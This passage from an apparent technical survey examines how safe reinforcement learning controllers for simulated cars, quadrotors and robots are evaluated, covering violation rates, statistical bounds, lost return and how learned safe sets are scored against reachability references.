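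Suppose that the dynamics and the policy are deterministic and that every episode is long enough for any violation to happen. An episode starting at x₀ then contains a violation exactly when x₀ lies outside S(π). Since S(π) lies inside S, there are two ways for this to happen: x₀ is outside S, or it is inside S but outside S(π). The probabilities add up:

share of episodes with a violation = P(x₀ ∉ S) + P(x₀ ∈ S and x₀ ∉ S(π)).

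The first term is the same for every policy, so training cannot reduce it. The second term is the avoidable part, which comes from starts where a better policy would have satisfied the constraint.

The car in the earlier example always brakes at 5 m/s², half of its limit, so it stops in time when d ≥ v²/10. If the starts are uniform over the box with d up to 10 m and v up to 10 m/s, it crashes in 33.3% of episodes. Full braking would have prevented half of those crashes, and the rest are unavoidable. If every episode instead starts at 3 m/s or less and at least 2 m from the obstacle, the same policy never crashes, because the car needs at most 0.9 m to stop.

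| Starting states, uniform over | Unavoidable | Avoidable | Violation rate (episodes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole box | 16.7% | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| The true safe set | 0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Speeds from 5 to 10 m/s | 29.2% | 29.2% | 58.3% |
| Speeds up to 3 m/s, distances from 2 m | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A car that brakes at only 2.25 m/s² would also pass the easy test in the last row, even though it crashes from 55% of the starting states in the box. The safest possible policy has a violation rate of 16.7% when the starts cover the whole box. Comparing rates from different starting distributions can therefore rank a bad policy above the safest possible one.

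The identity also implies that no policy can have a violation rate below P(x₀ ∉ S). Apart from sampling error, the lowest rate that any method reaches on a benchmark is therefore an upper bound on the unavoidable part.

With random transitions, the violation rate is the average over starts of φ(x₀, π), the probability that policy π ever violates the constraint from x₀. Ganai and colleagues estimate this probability. The unavoidable part of the rate is then the average over starts of the lowest violation probability that any policy can achieve from each start. A single start can contribute to both the avoidable and unavoidable parts. If the best policy fails from x in 10% of episodes and the tested policy fails in 30%, a third of the tested policy's failures from x are unavoidable.

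### Choices that change the number

Apart from the starting distribution, several reporting choices can change the rate without any change in the policy.

A violation rate depends partly on whether it counts episodes or time steps. Yu and colleagues report the share of time steps, and their quadrotor evaluation consists of four episodes of up to 360 steps. If a single step violates the constraint across four full-length episodes, the violation rate is 0.07% by steps but 25% by episodes. A step count also grows with the duration of each violation. If the simulator ends an episode at the first crash, a policy that always crashes adds only one violating step per episode.

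Episode length matters because short episodes miss late violations. A car that never brakes crashes within one second from half the starting states in the box, within five seconds from 90% of them, and eventually from every start at which it is moving. Random disturbances make the violation rate depend on episode length even for a good policy. If the probability of a violation is 0.1% per step, violations occur in 9.5% of 100-step episodes and 63% of 1,000-step episodes. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht et al., 2026) defines safety as avoiding failure with high probability over a finite horizon, because the noise it considers has no upper limit, which rules out guarantees for all future time.

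Violations during training come from a series of policies, each with its own safe set. Their number matters when the learning happens on a real machine, but it does not describe the final policy. Eisele and colleagues count failures during training. Their method trains a safety filter in a learned model of the dynamics before the policy acts in the environment. On a cart-pole task and a simulated walking robot, it had at least a hundred times fewer failures than the baselines, and at most one per run on the cart-pole. These totals leave out the earliest stage for every method. The new method starts from a recorded dataset, while two of the baselines interact with the environment for as many steps as the dataset contains before counting begins.

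The violation rate also depends on whether the test includes noise. Yu and colleagues explore with random actions during training but use only the mean action in evaluation. A test without noise can't distinguish a policy with a safety margin from one without. The car that brakes fully from the start and the car that coasts to the edge of S before braking have the same safe set, so both crash from 16.7% of the box. If the brakes are 5% weaker than expected, the first car crashes from 17.5% of the box, but the second crashes from every start at which it is moving.

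Simulated quadrupeds show a similar sensitivity. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) tested trained controllers with random action noise and sudden pushes, on flat and uneven ground. The success rate of a standard controller without a safety filter collapsed even when the noise was infrequent, and fell more gradually with pushes. Controllers with filters also got worse as disturbances became more frequent, though less steeply.

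Average cost differs from the share of episodes with any violation, because a policy can meet a limit on average cost and still violate the constraint in every episode.

### After a test without violations

A finite test can miss rare failures. If the true violation rate is p and the starts are independent random draws, N episodes in a row are free of violations with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this probability to 5% gives the 95% upper bound

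p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N.

After 100 episodes without a violation, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 1,000, it could be as high as about 0.3%, and lowering this upper bound to 0.01% takes about 30,000 episodes without a violation.

For the car, the bound implies a minimum braking rate if the tester draws starts uniformly from S and already knows that the policy brakes at a constant rate. At the 95% level, a hundred episodes without a crash rule out rates below about 8.7 m/s², and a thousand rule out rates below about 9.85 m/s². The car that brakes at 5 m/s² crashes from a fifth of S, so it would almost certainly crash at least once in either test.

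The bound applies only to the distribution from which the tester drew the starts. Time steps within an episode depend on one another, so 100 episodes of 360 steps count as 100 trials, not 36,000. Hand-picked starts don't support the bound. Hao and colleagues evaluated policies on an emergency-braking task from 15 fixed starts. Even if those starts had been random and all 15 episodes had succeeded, the upper bound on the violation rate would be 18%. In a deterministic system, repeating the same starts with the same policy adds no information.

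A successful episode can still prove that the states it visits are safe. If a car in a deterministic simulation stops before the obstacle and stays there, every state on its path is in S(π) and therefore in S. But an episode that ends with a quadruped still walking shows only that the robot stays up from each visited state until the episode ends.

### Quadrotor tracking and Safety Gym

Yu and colleagues use violation rates to compare their reachability method with a barrier function, a safety index, a Lagrangian penalty and a fixed penalty. In the first comparison, a simulated quadrotor moving in a vertical plane is meant to follow a circle of radius 1 m centred at a height of 1 m, while the constraint requires it to stay between 0.5 and 1.5 m. Two thirds of the circle lies outside those limits, so perfect tracking would break the constraint in about two thirds of the time steps. The reward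 penalises tracking error, so it conflicts with the constraint.

All five methods build on the same reinforcement learning algorithm, and the results are averages over five training runs. Training episodes start from a wide range of positions and speeds, and a third of the starting altitudes already break the constraint. The evaluation uses four starts at rest from which hovering would keep the quadrotor safe, so the policy could have avoided any violation. But the evaluation doesn't include starts where the quadrotor is already moving, which make the constraint harder to satisfy.

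The reachability method had no violations and tracked the circle closely within the permitted altitudes. The Lagrangian and fixed-penalty policies earned higher returns by breaking the constraint. The policy with the safety index flew above the upper altitude limit. The policy with the barrier function also had no violations, but it moved only horizontally and tracked the circle badly.

The barrier condition, ḣ + 0.1h ≤ 0, explains the horizontal flight. At mid-height h is −0.5, so the quadrotor may approach the nearer altitude limit at no more than 0.05 m/s, and it must move even more slowly closer to the limit. Yu and colleagues plotted the resulting set at vertical speeds of 1 m/s up and down, and it contained none of the permitted altitudes. Yet if cutting the thrust slows a level quadrotor at close to 9.8 m/s², one climbing at 1 m/s needs only about 5 cm to stop, so roughly 95% of the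 permitted altitudes are truly safe at that speed. The barrier function labelled all of them unsafe, and its policy still had a perfect safety record.

The second comparison uses Safety Gym, where simulated robots reach goals while avoiding hazards or pillars, using sensor readings instead of the full state. The reachability method had the lowest violation rates, with returns comparable to or better than those of the other constrained methods. The violation rates of the barrier function and the safety index oscillated around zero. Yu and colleagues infer that their method "learns the feasible sets more exactly".

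The quadrotor results undermine that inference, because two methods both had zero violations although one method's set was far too small. A low violation rate shows that S(π) covers most of the tested starts, but L can still be inaccurate, because a policy can stay safe by avoiding every situation where L's errors would matter. Shrinking L usually makes violations rarer, so the rate is an especially poor way to detect an overly cautious L.

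The baselines' extra violations in Safety Gym also have other possible causes. Yu and colleagues estimated distances and relative speeds from the sensors, so the inputs to the barrier function and the safety index were inexact. They also reused both functions' parameters from the quadrotor task. The comparison is fair evidence against those settings but weak evidence about barrier functions and safety indices in general.

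The reachability method did not do as well overall in later tests. Ganai and colleagues ran it on six simulated tasks with random transitions or random policies, for which it was not designed. It tended to have either high reward and high cost, as on a ball-running task, or low reward and low cost, as on a car navigation task. On a button-pressing task, it earned slightly more reward than their own method, RESPO, but had more than three times as many violations. The barrier function method again gave up reward for lower cost.

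### Current benchmark results

Hao and colleagues recently compared eight methods on Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. Their own method, CCPO, adjusts each policy update to both raise the return and reduce the predicted risk. CPO, PPO-Lagrangian, CUP and P3O all limit the average cost. Feasible region iteration, described earlier, labels states for a neural barrier function. The table gives the percentage of episodes with a violation, followed by the return, for six of the eight methods. The figures are means over five runs and come from the last 10% of training.

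| Method | PointGoal | CarGoal | DoggoGoal | RacecarGoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCPO | 4.9 / 23.7 | 0.5 / 28.6 | 0.3 / 25.1 | 4.5 / 13.9 |
| CPO | 50.2 / 22.4 | 46.9 / 12.7 | 4.8 / 25.7 | 26.1 / 17.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 46.5 / 19.3 | 48.5 / 25.8 | 3.3 / 21.9 | 17.6 / 3.3 |
| CUP | 41.1 / 21.0 | 16.5 / −1.4 | 2.1 / 17.5 | 15.2 / 4.0 |
| P3O | 17.4 / 6.8 | 12.6 / 7.8 | 1.8 / 18.2 | 7.3 / 0.6 |
| Feasible region iteration | 4.8 / 18.1 | 6.6 / 30.7 | 8.3 / 10.1 | 83.6 / 25.9 |

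If all methods faced the same distribution of starts, the lowest violation rate in each column is an upper bound on the rate of unavoidable violations. On CarGoal, CCPO had violations in 0.5% of episodes, so unavoidable violations can account for only about half a percentage point of CPO's 46.9%. On PointGoal and RacecarGoal the bound is looser, at nearly 5%. The violations within that bound could come from flaws in the policy or from layouts that no policy can handle safely.

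The methods with a cost limit aim for a low average cost rather than few episodes with violations. Their violation rates, which are much higher than CCPO's, may therefore reflect this different target as much as a failure to reach it.

Feasible region iteration had one of the two lowest violation rates on PointGoal but by far the highest on RacecarGoal, so we can learn little about a method from a single benchmark. Its violation rate also varied widely between training runs. On DoggoGoal, the mean over five runs was 8.3%, with a standard deviation of 10.1 percentage points. Someone deploying one of those policies would need the rate for that policy, because the mean could be far from it.

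### Lost return as a measure of conservatism

A violation rate shows little about whether a policy is too cautious, so researchers often look at the policy's return. If two policies are equally safe but one has a lower return, it is natural to suspect that its safe set is too small.

In their work on feasible policy iteration, Yang and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that optimal performance requires the largest control invariant set. They consider the best return a policy can earn while staying inside a given control invariant set. Enlarging the set adds permitted actions, so this return cannot fall. If the set is all of S, the return equals the best that any policy with the largest possible safe set can earn.

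That conclusion holds for a policy that has to perform well from every state in S, because a smaller set leaves some of those states out. But a policy confined to a smaller set may lose no return from a particular start. For the simplified car that brakes at a constant rate and is penalized for its squared acceleration, the safe braking rate with the smallest penalty is v²/(2d). At that rate, d/v² stays constant while the car slows down, so a car that starts with d ≥ v²/10 never leaves that region. The region covers only 80% of S, but confining the car to it doesn't reduce the return from any start inside it.

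The opposite problem is more common, because return can fall for reasons unrelated to the size of the set. For starts inside a protected set K, let R₀ be the best return without any constraint, R_S the best return of a policy that keeps the constraint, R_K the best return of a policy that stays in K, and R(π) the return that the trained policy earns. Then

R₀ − R(π) = (R₀ − R_S) + (R_S − R_K) + (R_K − R(π)).

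R₀ − R_S is the return lost to the constraint itself, which even a perfect method would lose. It is large in the quadrotor task because most of the circle is out of bounds. Comparing a safe policy with one that is unconstrained or violates the constraint therefore overstates the safe policy's conservatism. On RacecarGoal, feasible region iteration achieved almost twice the return of CCPO but violated the constraint in 83.6% of its episodes, so the difference in return does not show that CCPO was too cautious.

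R_S − R_K is the loss from a set that is too small. R_K − R(π) is the loss from all other causes, including a barrier condition that slows motion inside a correct set, incomplete training and poor exploration. The Safety-Gymnasium results include clear examples of poor training. On CarGoal, CUP had a return of −1.4 and still had violations in 16.5% of episodes. P3O on PointGoal also combined a low return with frequent violations. Excess caution is unlikely to explain either result.

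A policy can be safe and earn almost no reward even when its training method learns no safe set. Ganai and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with a cost limit of zero and got few violations but almost no reward. PPO-Lagrangian uses a single multiplier and does not represent a set of safe states, so an overly small learned set cannot explain the low reward.

Comparing a policy's return with the best return possible under the constraint excludes the loss that the constraint itself causes. Hao and colleagues computed the lowest possible cost from each of the 15 starts in their emergency-braking test, counting braking effort, changes in acceleration and speed. CCPO and CPO both avoided a collision every time, so their violation rates were identical. CCPO's cost was on average 1.05% above the optimum and CPO's was 39.44% above it, so lost return clearly adds information here. CPO does not confine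 the car to a protected set, so its gap must come from how the policy drives. We can't tell from the figure alone whether the policy is needlessly cautious or the search for a better one was unfinished.

A lower return also doesn't always come with fewer violations. Ju and colleagues varied how far ahead their safety filter looks and found that a horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, gave the best compromise. At 50 steps the return tended to fall, and under strong disturbances the success rate could fall too. They attribute this partly to excessive caution and partly to the difficulty of training a predictor over a longer horizon.

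Return is most informative about conservatism when only one part of the method changes. Eisele and colleagues removed the training term that encourages their filter to leave more actions available to the policy. On the cart-pole task, the filter still prevented failures well, but the return dropped, most plausibly because the filter had become more restrictive. Identifying which safe states it excluded would require comparing its set with a reference.

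## Scoring a learned safe set against a reference

The direct way to judge a learned safe set L is to compare it with the true safe set S, state by state. For most systems nobody knows S exactly, so researchers use the best approximation they can compute as a reference.

### Where a reference comes from

For the braking car, a formula is enough: S is the set d ≥ v²/20 in continuous time. Such formulas are rare, but they exist for some large systems too. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Contract2Reach*, use one for a benchmark with 40 state variables, in which one "publisher" x₀ influences 39 "subscribers". The task is to bring the whole system into a small target region within one second, so a state counts as safe if the controller can reach the target from it. Neither the subscribers nor the controls affect the publisher, so its path is known in advance. Given that path, each subscriber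 evolves independently. By time s, its control can shift it by at most δ(s) from the position x̄ᵢ(s) that it would reach without control. The controller can therefore reach the target exactly when some time s within the second satisfies

x₀(s)² + (1/39) Σ max{|x̄ᵢ(s)| − δ(s), 0}² < 0.25².

A search over the single variable s replaces a calculation in 40 dimensions.

The general method solves the one-step equation for the reachability value V on a grid. Its continuous-time version is a Hamilton-Jacobi equation, hence the name "Hamilton-Jacobi solution" for the result. The calculation has four steps:

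1. Spread grid points over the state space and store V = h at each one.
2. From each grid point, simulate one step for a range of actions, and estimate V at each next state by interpolating between the surrounding grid points.
3. Replace the stored value by the larger of h and the smallest of those estimates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values stop changing, then label a state safe if V ≤ 0.

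The computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables because each one multiplies the number of grid points. With 100 points per variable, the car needs 10⁴ points, a three-variable system needs 10⁶, and a six-variable system needs 10¹². At four bytes per value, the six-variable grid takes up four terabytes. A quadrotor model with 13 variables would need 10²⁶ points. By contrast, Jang and Xiao say a three-variable problem takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds to solve.

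Beyond about six state variables, the usual substitute is to search for a safe trajectory from each test state. For a quadrotor with ten state variables, Jang and Xiao try about a thousand random control sequences per state and count the state as safe if at least one sequence avoids every obstacle. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* searches more systematically but uses the results as training labels, not as a test. When the action enters the dynamics linearly, the best action lies at a corner of the permitted range, so the search only has to try those. For the car, the corners are coasting and full braking, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences over ten steps.

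A search like this bounds the true set only from inside. A successful sequence proves that the state is safe for the length of the simulation, but if every sequence tried fails, another may still succeed. The search can therefore miss many safe states. Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025), in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, tested two policies on a simulated racing car at speeds above 6 m/s. A sampling-based planner kept the car on the track from 69.38% of the starts, and a learned policy did so from 76.87%. Using the planner's successes as the reference would have counted at least 7.49% of all starts as unsafe even though the learned policy kept the car on the track from them.

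### Errors in the reference

A reference can be wrong even when it comes from an exact formula. The formula d ≥ v²/20 labels a start at 5.2 m and 10 m/s as safe, but the car simulated in 0.1 s steps needs 5.5 m to stop.

This error is big enough to affect a comparison between methods. A learned set that was exactly right for the simulation would cover 80.8% of the box instead of the formula's 83.3%, so it would appear to miss 3.1% of the safe states. A network that reproduced the formula would get a perfect score, even though 3.1% of the states it labels safe are doomed in the simulation.

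The reference safe set also depends on the time horizon. Lee and colleagues test their method on a drone that moves vertically between a floor and a ceiling 3 m apart, with a thrust parameter K between 0 and 12. Its largest upward acceleration is K minus 9.8 m/s². For any K below 9.8, the drone must eventually hit the floor, so the true safe set is empty. But the benchmark checks safety over only 1.2 seconds, so its reference still contains a thin safe region at K = 0.48. A learned function that matches this reference labels those states safe even though the drone will hit the floor later.

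Grid solutions also have interpolation errors, which matter most near the boundary. Jang and Xiao allow for this by counting a state as false-safe only if it is unsafe by more than the grid's tolerance.

### Error rates and their denominators

Let |A| be the size of a set A, measured as an area for the car or as a share of random test states in higher dimensions. The common measures are:

- **Volume:** |L| divided by the size of the whole test region.
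- **False-safe share of the labels:** the doomed states in L, divided by |L|. Lee and colleagues use this one.
- **False-safe share of the doomed states:** the same doomed states, divided by the size of everything outside S.
- **False-unsafe rate:** the part of S outside L, divided by |S|. Jang and Xiao report the complement, |L ∩ S|/|S|, and call it recovery.
- **Overlap, or intersection over union (IoU):** |L ∩ S|/|L ∪ S|, which is 1 only if the two sets match.

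The table gives these values for three learned sets for the car, using the continuous-time S and the box with d up to 10 m and v up to 10 m/s.

| Learned set | Volume | False-safe, share of L | False-safe, share of doomed states | False-unsafe, share of S | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d ≥ 0.02v² | 93.3% | 10.7% | 60.0% | 0% | 89.3% |
| d ≥ 0.4v | 80.0% | 1.2% | 5.6% | 5.1% | 93.8% |
| d ≥ 0.5v² | 29.8% | 0% | 0% | 64.2% | 35.8% |

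The set d ≥ 0.02v² would be correct for a car that could brake at 25 m/s². It includes every safe state, but about 10.7% of the states it labels safe are doomed. Those mislabeled states make up 60% of all doomed states. A reader who compared one paper's 10.7% with another's 60% would draw a false conclusion, because the two percentages have different denominators. The set d ≥ 0.5v² contains only safe states but leaves out almost two thirds of S.

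IoU gives both kinds of error the same weight. The cautious set d ≥ 0.077v² has almost the same IoU as d ≥ 0.02v², about 89%, but only the latter contains doomed states. This difference matters for safety, so a paper that reports IoU should also report the false-safe rate.

The test region also affects the scores. If the box extended to 100 m, the IoU of d ≥ 0.02v² would rise from 89.3% to 99.0%, and the false-safe share of its labels would fall to 1.0%, because most of the added states are easy. But it would still accept 60% of the doomed states. Quadrotor benchmarks have the same problem. In Park and Tu (2026), *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, the best controller for a 13-variable quadrotor avoids the obstacle from 94.6% of random starts. A function that labelled every state safe would get an IoU of 94.6% against that controller's successes.

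Metric names, like denominators, vary in meaning between papers. Wang and Zhang treat safe states as the positive class, so their false negatives are safe states labelled unsafe. *ConDR* treats doomed states as positive, so its false negatives are doomed states labelled safe. Park and Tu print a formula for "precision" that divides by the number of truly safe states, which is the usual definition of recall. On a pursuit task, their method has a "precision" of 1.0000 and an IoU of 0.9854. If the score follows the printed formula, all the errors are false-safe, but if it is precision in the usual sense, they are all false-unsafe.

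### Why volume needs a matched error rate

Computing the volume of L requires no reference, which makes it a popular measure for large systems, but it doesn't show whether L contains the right states. The rule d ≥ v/3 accepts 83.3% of the car's box, exactly the volume of S, but it mislabels 2.5% of the box as safe and another 2.5% as unsafe. Feng, Qiu and Bansal found a worse case on the racing-car task, where the learned safe set of a neural barrier function overlapped heavily with states in which the car was already off the track.

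A low false-safe rate on its own is equally uninformative, because an empty set has no false-safe states. In *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025), fine-tuning often left the baseline network with an empty safe set, particularly for a unicycle and a robot arm. The proposed network kept sets of size 0.76 and 0.63 on these two systems, though its verified sets were still smaller than the true ones.

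A fairer comparison adjusts the functions until they make equally many dangerous errors, then compares the volumes they label safe. For the car, adding a large enough constant margin to the required distance removes every false-safe state. The rule d ≥ 0.02v² needs an extra 3 m and then keeps 76% of S, while the rule d ≥ 0.4v needs 1 m and keeps 84%. The linear rule's lower false-safe rate therefore came partly from the better shape of its boundary, and not just from labelling fewer states safe.

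*ConDR* applies this test to its own method and to DeepReach, which trains a network to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi equation at sampled states. On a three-variable benchmark, when both methods missed doomed states at the same rate, ConDR labelled less of the state space doomed. On a six-variable benchmark, the volumes differed by at most 0.0003. When the functions were used as safety filters on the three-variable system, ConDR prevented all collisions without a margin. The baselines needed a margin of at least 0.03 to do the same, and then intervened 60% to 80% more often. Feng, Qiu and Bansal instead use a statistical procedure to set the margin and report the volume that remains.

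### Validity and coverage

Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*, test the barrier conditions at randomly sampled states, so they don't need a reference. They propose two measures. Coverage is the share of sampled states classified as safe, meaning B(x) ≤ 0. Validity is the share of sampled states that meet both conditions for a barrier function: if the state violates the constraint, then B(x) > 0, and if B(x) ≤ 0, then some action leads to a next state x′ with B(x′) ≤ (1 − α)B(x).

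A state that the function labels unsafe passes automatically. Labelling every state unsafe therefore gives a validity of 1 and a coverage of 0, which is why the two measures should be reported together. If every state passes, not just every sampled one, L is control invariant and lies inside S.

When validity is below 1, it depends on α as well as on the labels, so it is not the share of correct labels. For B = −d + 0.02v² in the stepped simulation, 12.6% of the box is doomed but labelled safe. With α = 0.1, the value that Tan and colleagues use, validity is 68%, because many cars that could stop in time still cannot satisfy the inequality. With α = 1 and the same labels, validity rises to 97%, because doomed cars deep inside the set again pass a one-step check. For B = −d + 0.5v² and α = 0.1, validity is above 99.9% and coverage is 29.8%.

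Tan and colleagues tested the measures on CartPole, where a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The constraint requires the cart to stay within 2.4 units of the centre and the pole within 12° of vertical. Each step within these limits earns a reward of 1, up to 500 per episode. They trained a network for two million steps to predict the discounted sum of these rewards under the best actions. With a discount factor of 0.99, this value is 100 for a state that can stay safe forever and lower for one that cannot. They labelled a state safe if its predicted value was at least 50, and proved that this threshold tolerates some prediction error.

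The table gives averages over five training runs for three versions of the network. The bounded version can only output values in the possible range, from 0 to 100. The version with extra training also learned to assign value 0 to states that violate the constraint. The last column shows the return when the network filters a policy that pushes at random, replacing any push it labels unsafe with the one it rates highest.

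| Network | Return of its own policy | Validity | Coverage | Return when filtering random pushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 493 | 0.476 | 0.767 | 9.4 |
| Bounded output | 500 | 0.752 | 0.477 | 21.3 |
| Plain, extra training on violations | 465 | 0.603 | 0.595 | 21.3 |

The plain network's own policy earned 493 of a possible 500, yet more than half of the sampled states failed a barrier condition. When the same network was used as a filter, the pole fell or the cart left its range after about nine steps. These results are compatible because the network only has to rank two actions correctly in the states its own policy visits to balance the pole, while the safe set depends on how high the value is in every state, including those only a bad policy would reach. Training error was also a poor guide to validity, since the network with extra training had the lowest error of the three but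 not the highest validity.

Validity and coverage traded off throughout training. Part of the trade-off is built in, because only states labelled safe can fail a condition. If both measures use the same samples, about 68% of the states the plain network labelled safe failed, compared with 52% for the bounded network. So the bounded network's higher validity comes partly from labelling fewer states safe and partly from better labels.

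A network with both changes reached a validity close to 1 and was the best filter, but it did not prevent every violation. Tan and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to sampling, since validity at sampled states is statistical evidence and not proof.

### Monotone Viability Learning on the Dubins car

Computing a reference safe set on a grid takes little computation when the system has only three state variables. Wang and Zhang used such a reference to test Monotone Viability Learning on a Dubins car, a standard model of a car that moves at constant speed and is controlled only by steering. The car has to avoid a round obstacle of radius 0.8 in a square 6 units wide. The reference grid has 91 × 91 × 40 points, for the two position coordinates and the heading.

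Wang and Zhang scored each method on 60,000 test states. The obstacle fills less than 6% of the square, so a uniform sample would contain mostly easy states. They therefore drew half of the positions from a ring around the obstacle. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Method | IoU | False-safe rate | False-unsafe rate | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone Viability Learning | 99.34% | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 s |
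| FVI | 99.07% | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 s |
| FISOR | 94.48% | 0% | 5.52% | 84 s |

FISOR learned a discounted value function from the same recorded data as Monotone Viability Learning, while FVI had access to the true dynamics. The top two methods differ in IoU by 0.27 percentage points, and the standard deviation of Monotone Viability Learning's score is 0.25, so three runs don't show which is more accurate. The difference in training time is much clearer.

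FISOR has the lowest IoU, but it is the only method that didn't label any doomed test state as safe. Someone who wants a safety monitor and can accept losing 5.5% of the safe states might reasonably prefer it. The best comparison would add a margin to the other two methods that removes their false-safe states, and then measure how much of S they keep.

As expected for the shrinking sequence, the false-safe rate fell sharply as the number of rounds increased, while the false-unsafe rate stayed low throughout. Average IoU passed 99% after eight rounds.

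### When the learned policy supplies the reference

For larger systems, researchers often run the learned policy from many starting states and use the states from which it stays safe as the reference. That set is the policy's safe set S(π), at least up to the simulation's time horizon, rather than the true safe set S. The resulting rates measure how well the learned function predicts whether its own policy will stay safe.

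Scoring the learned set against policy rollouts instead of S distorts the false-unsafe rate most. Suppose a car's policy brakes at only 1 m/s², and the learned set is d ≥ 0.5v². The set contains exactly the states from which the policy avoids a crash, so the rollouts give a false-unsafe rate of zero and an IoU of 1. Yet the set excludes 64.2% of the states in S. The rollouts don't reveal this error because the policy brakes too weakly to avoid a crash from those states.

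The false-safe rate errs in the other direction. If the learned set is exactly S but the policy brakes at 5 m/s², a fifth of the states labelled safe end in a crash. The labels correctly mark states from which a crash can be avoided, but they don't predict whether this policy will avoid it. The 20% is the relevant number for someone about to deploy the policy, but it isn't evidence that the set is wrong. Since S(π) lies inside S, the measured rate can be higher than the true share of false-safe labels but not lower, provided that the rollouts are long enough.

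Comparing methods by such rates is therefore risky, because each method is scored against a different reference. Methods can also directly train the learned value to agree with the learned policy. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, fine-tune their value network on rollouts of the learned policies, with extra weight on states that the network labels safe but the rollouts show to be unsafe. This brings the value closer to what the policy does, but does not show that the learned set is close to S. Pooling the rollouts from all methods is a partial remedy, because a starting state is safe if any tested policy succeeds from it. All methods then share one reference, which is at least as large as any single policy's safe set.

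Park and Tu's results on the 40-variable system show that a controller can perform almost as well when its learned set is badly wrong as when the set is accurate. A plain network trained on the Hamilton-Jacobi equation had an IoU of 0, but its controller succeeded from 38.8% of the starts. Park and Tu's own method had an IoU of 0.988, and its controller succeeded from 39.9%. The controllers performed similarly because they use only the slope of the value function to choose actions. Adding a constant to the function doesn't change the actions, but it moves the boundary of the set and can leave the set empty.

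### Boundary errors that volume scores hide

Lee and colleagues run the learned controller from a million random starts and score their method, Contract2Reach, against the controller's successes. Contract2Reach divides the time horizon into short slices and learns a value function for each, working backwards from the end. The strongest competing method is Feng, Qiu and Bansal's MPC-DeepReach, which uses values from sampled plans to guide the training of DeepReach.

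Lee and colleagues also compare the learned boundary with an independent reference, which is a grid solution for the drone and the formula for the 40-variable system. They take 100 two-dimensional slices through the state space and count the boundary curves on each. The table shows each method at the learning rate that gave it the highest IoU.

| System | Method | IoU | False-safe, share of L | Slices with the wrong number of curves | Slices with no learned boundary |
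|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical drone | Contract2Reach | 0.996 | 0.06% | 1% | 1% |
| Vertical drone | MPC-DeepReach | 0.974 | 1.41% | 1% | 1% |
| Quadrotor, 13 variables | Contract2Reach | 0.993 | 0.24% | no reference | no reference |
| Quadrotor, 13 variables | MPC-DeepReach | 0.998 | 0.14% | no reference | no reference |
| Publisher-subscriber, 40 variables | Contract2Reach | 0.963 | 3.04% | 27% | 0% |
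| Publisher-subscriber, 40 variables | MPC-DeepReach | 0.983 | 0.25% | 72% | 9% |

On the drone, Contract2Reach is better by both volume measures. Plain DeepReach labelled nearly the whole state space safe, with an IoU of 0.186 and a false-safe share of 81.4%. These add up to 1, which is possible only if its set included every state from which its controller succeeded.

In 40 dimensions, the volume and boundary scores conflict. MPC-DeepReach has the higher IoU and far fewer false-safe states, but its boundary has the wrong number of curves on 72% of the slices. On 9% of them it has no boundary, so it labels every state the same even though the true boundary crosses the slice.

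The random starts miss these errors because they almost never land near the slices. On each slice, some of the subscribers vary together and the rest share a fixed value. In a random start, every subscriber takes its own value between −1 and 1, so the average of the 39 squared values is close to 1/3, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. On one slice, 27 subscribers are fixed at −0.25. When the other 12 are at zero, the average is 0.04, which is six standard deviations below 1/3, so a million random starts are unlikely to include even one such state.

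Such states still matter in use because the target region requires an average below 0.0625, so every successful trajectory ends in states that the random starts do not cover. A controller that re-evaluates the same value function along the way would then rely on untested labels.

The boundary scores don't show that Contract2Reach is clearly better either. It still gets the number of curves wrong on 27% of the slices, and 3% of the states it labels safe fail under its own controller. Averaged over several learning rates, its IoU on this system falls to 0.922, compared with 0.980 for MPC-DeepReach, though it gets the number of curves wrong on 37% of the slices, compared with 52% for MPC-DeepReach. Park and Tu's measurements also point to a weakness in MPC-DeepReach that volume scores miss. On the 40-variable system, MPC-DeepReach's IoU was within half a percentage point of their own method's,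 but its error against the true value function was almost six times as large.

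## Why learned safe sets are inexact

Comparing a learned safe set L with a reference measures L's errors but does not identify their causes. A hand-written barrier can be invalid, a multiplier network can fail to distinguish neighbouring states, and the reference itself can be wrong. Functions trained on data have further sources of error. Some of these can push L in only one direction, making it either too large or too small, so the direction of an error is a clue to its cause.

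### Discounting

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, discounted the reachability value to make it learnable. Recall the discounted equation for a fixed policy:

V(x, π) = (1 − γ)h(x) + γ max{h(x), V(x′, π)}.

Suppose h is −1 for n steps and then stays at +1. At the violation, the equation gives V = 1. If the value at some later state is 2γᵏ − 1, the value one step earlier is −(1 − γ) + γ(2γᵏ − 1) = 2γᵏ⁺¹ − 1. Working back from the violation, where k = 0, gives

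V = 2γⁿ − 1.

This is at most zero when γⁿ ≤ 1/2. With γ = 0.99, that first happens at n = 69, so an exact learner labels a state safe even if its violation is certain, provided the violation is 69 or more steps away. The limit is 7 steps for γ = 0.9 and 693 for γ = 0.999. Because the limit is a number of steps, its duration depends on the time step. For γ = 0.99, it is 6.9 s at a time step of 0.1 s and 1.4 s at 0.02 s. Shortening the time step without raising γ therefore makes the bias worse.

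If we interpret γ as the probability that the episode continues after each step, V is the expected worst value of h before the episode ends. The label changes to safe when the episode is more likely to end before the violation than to reach it.

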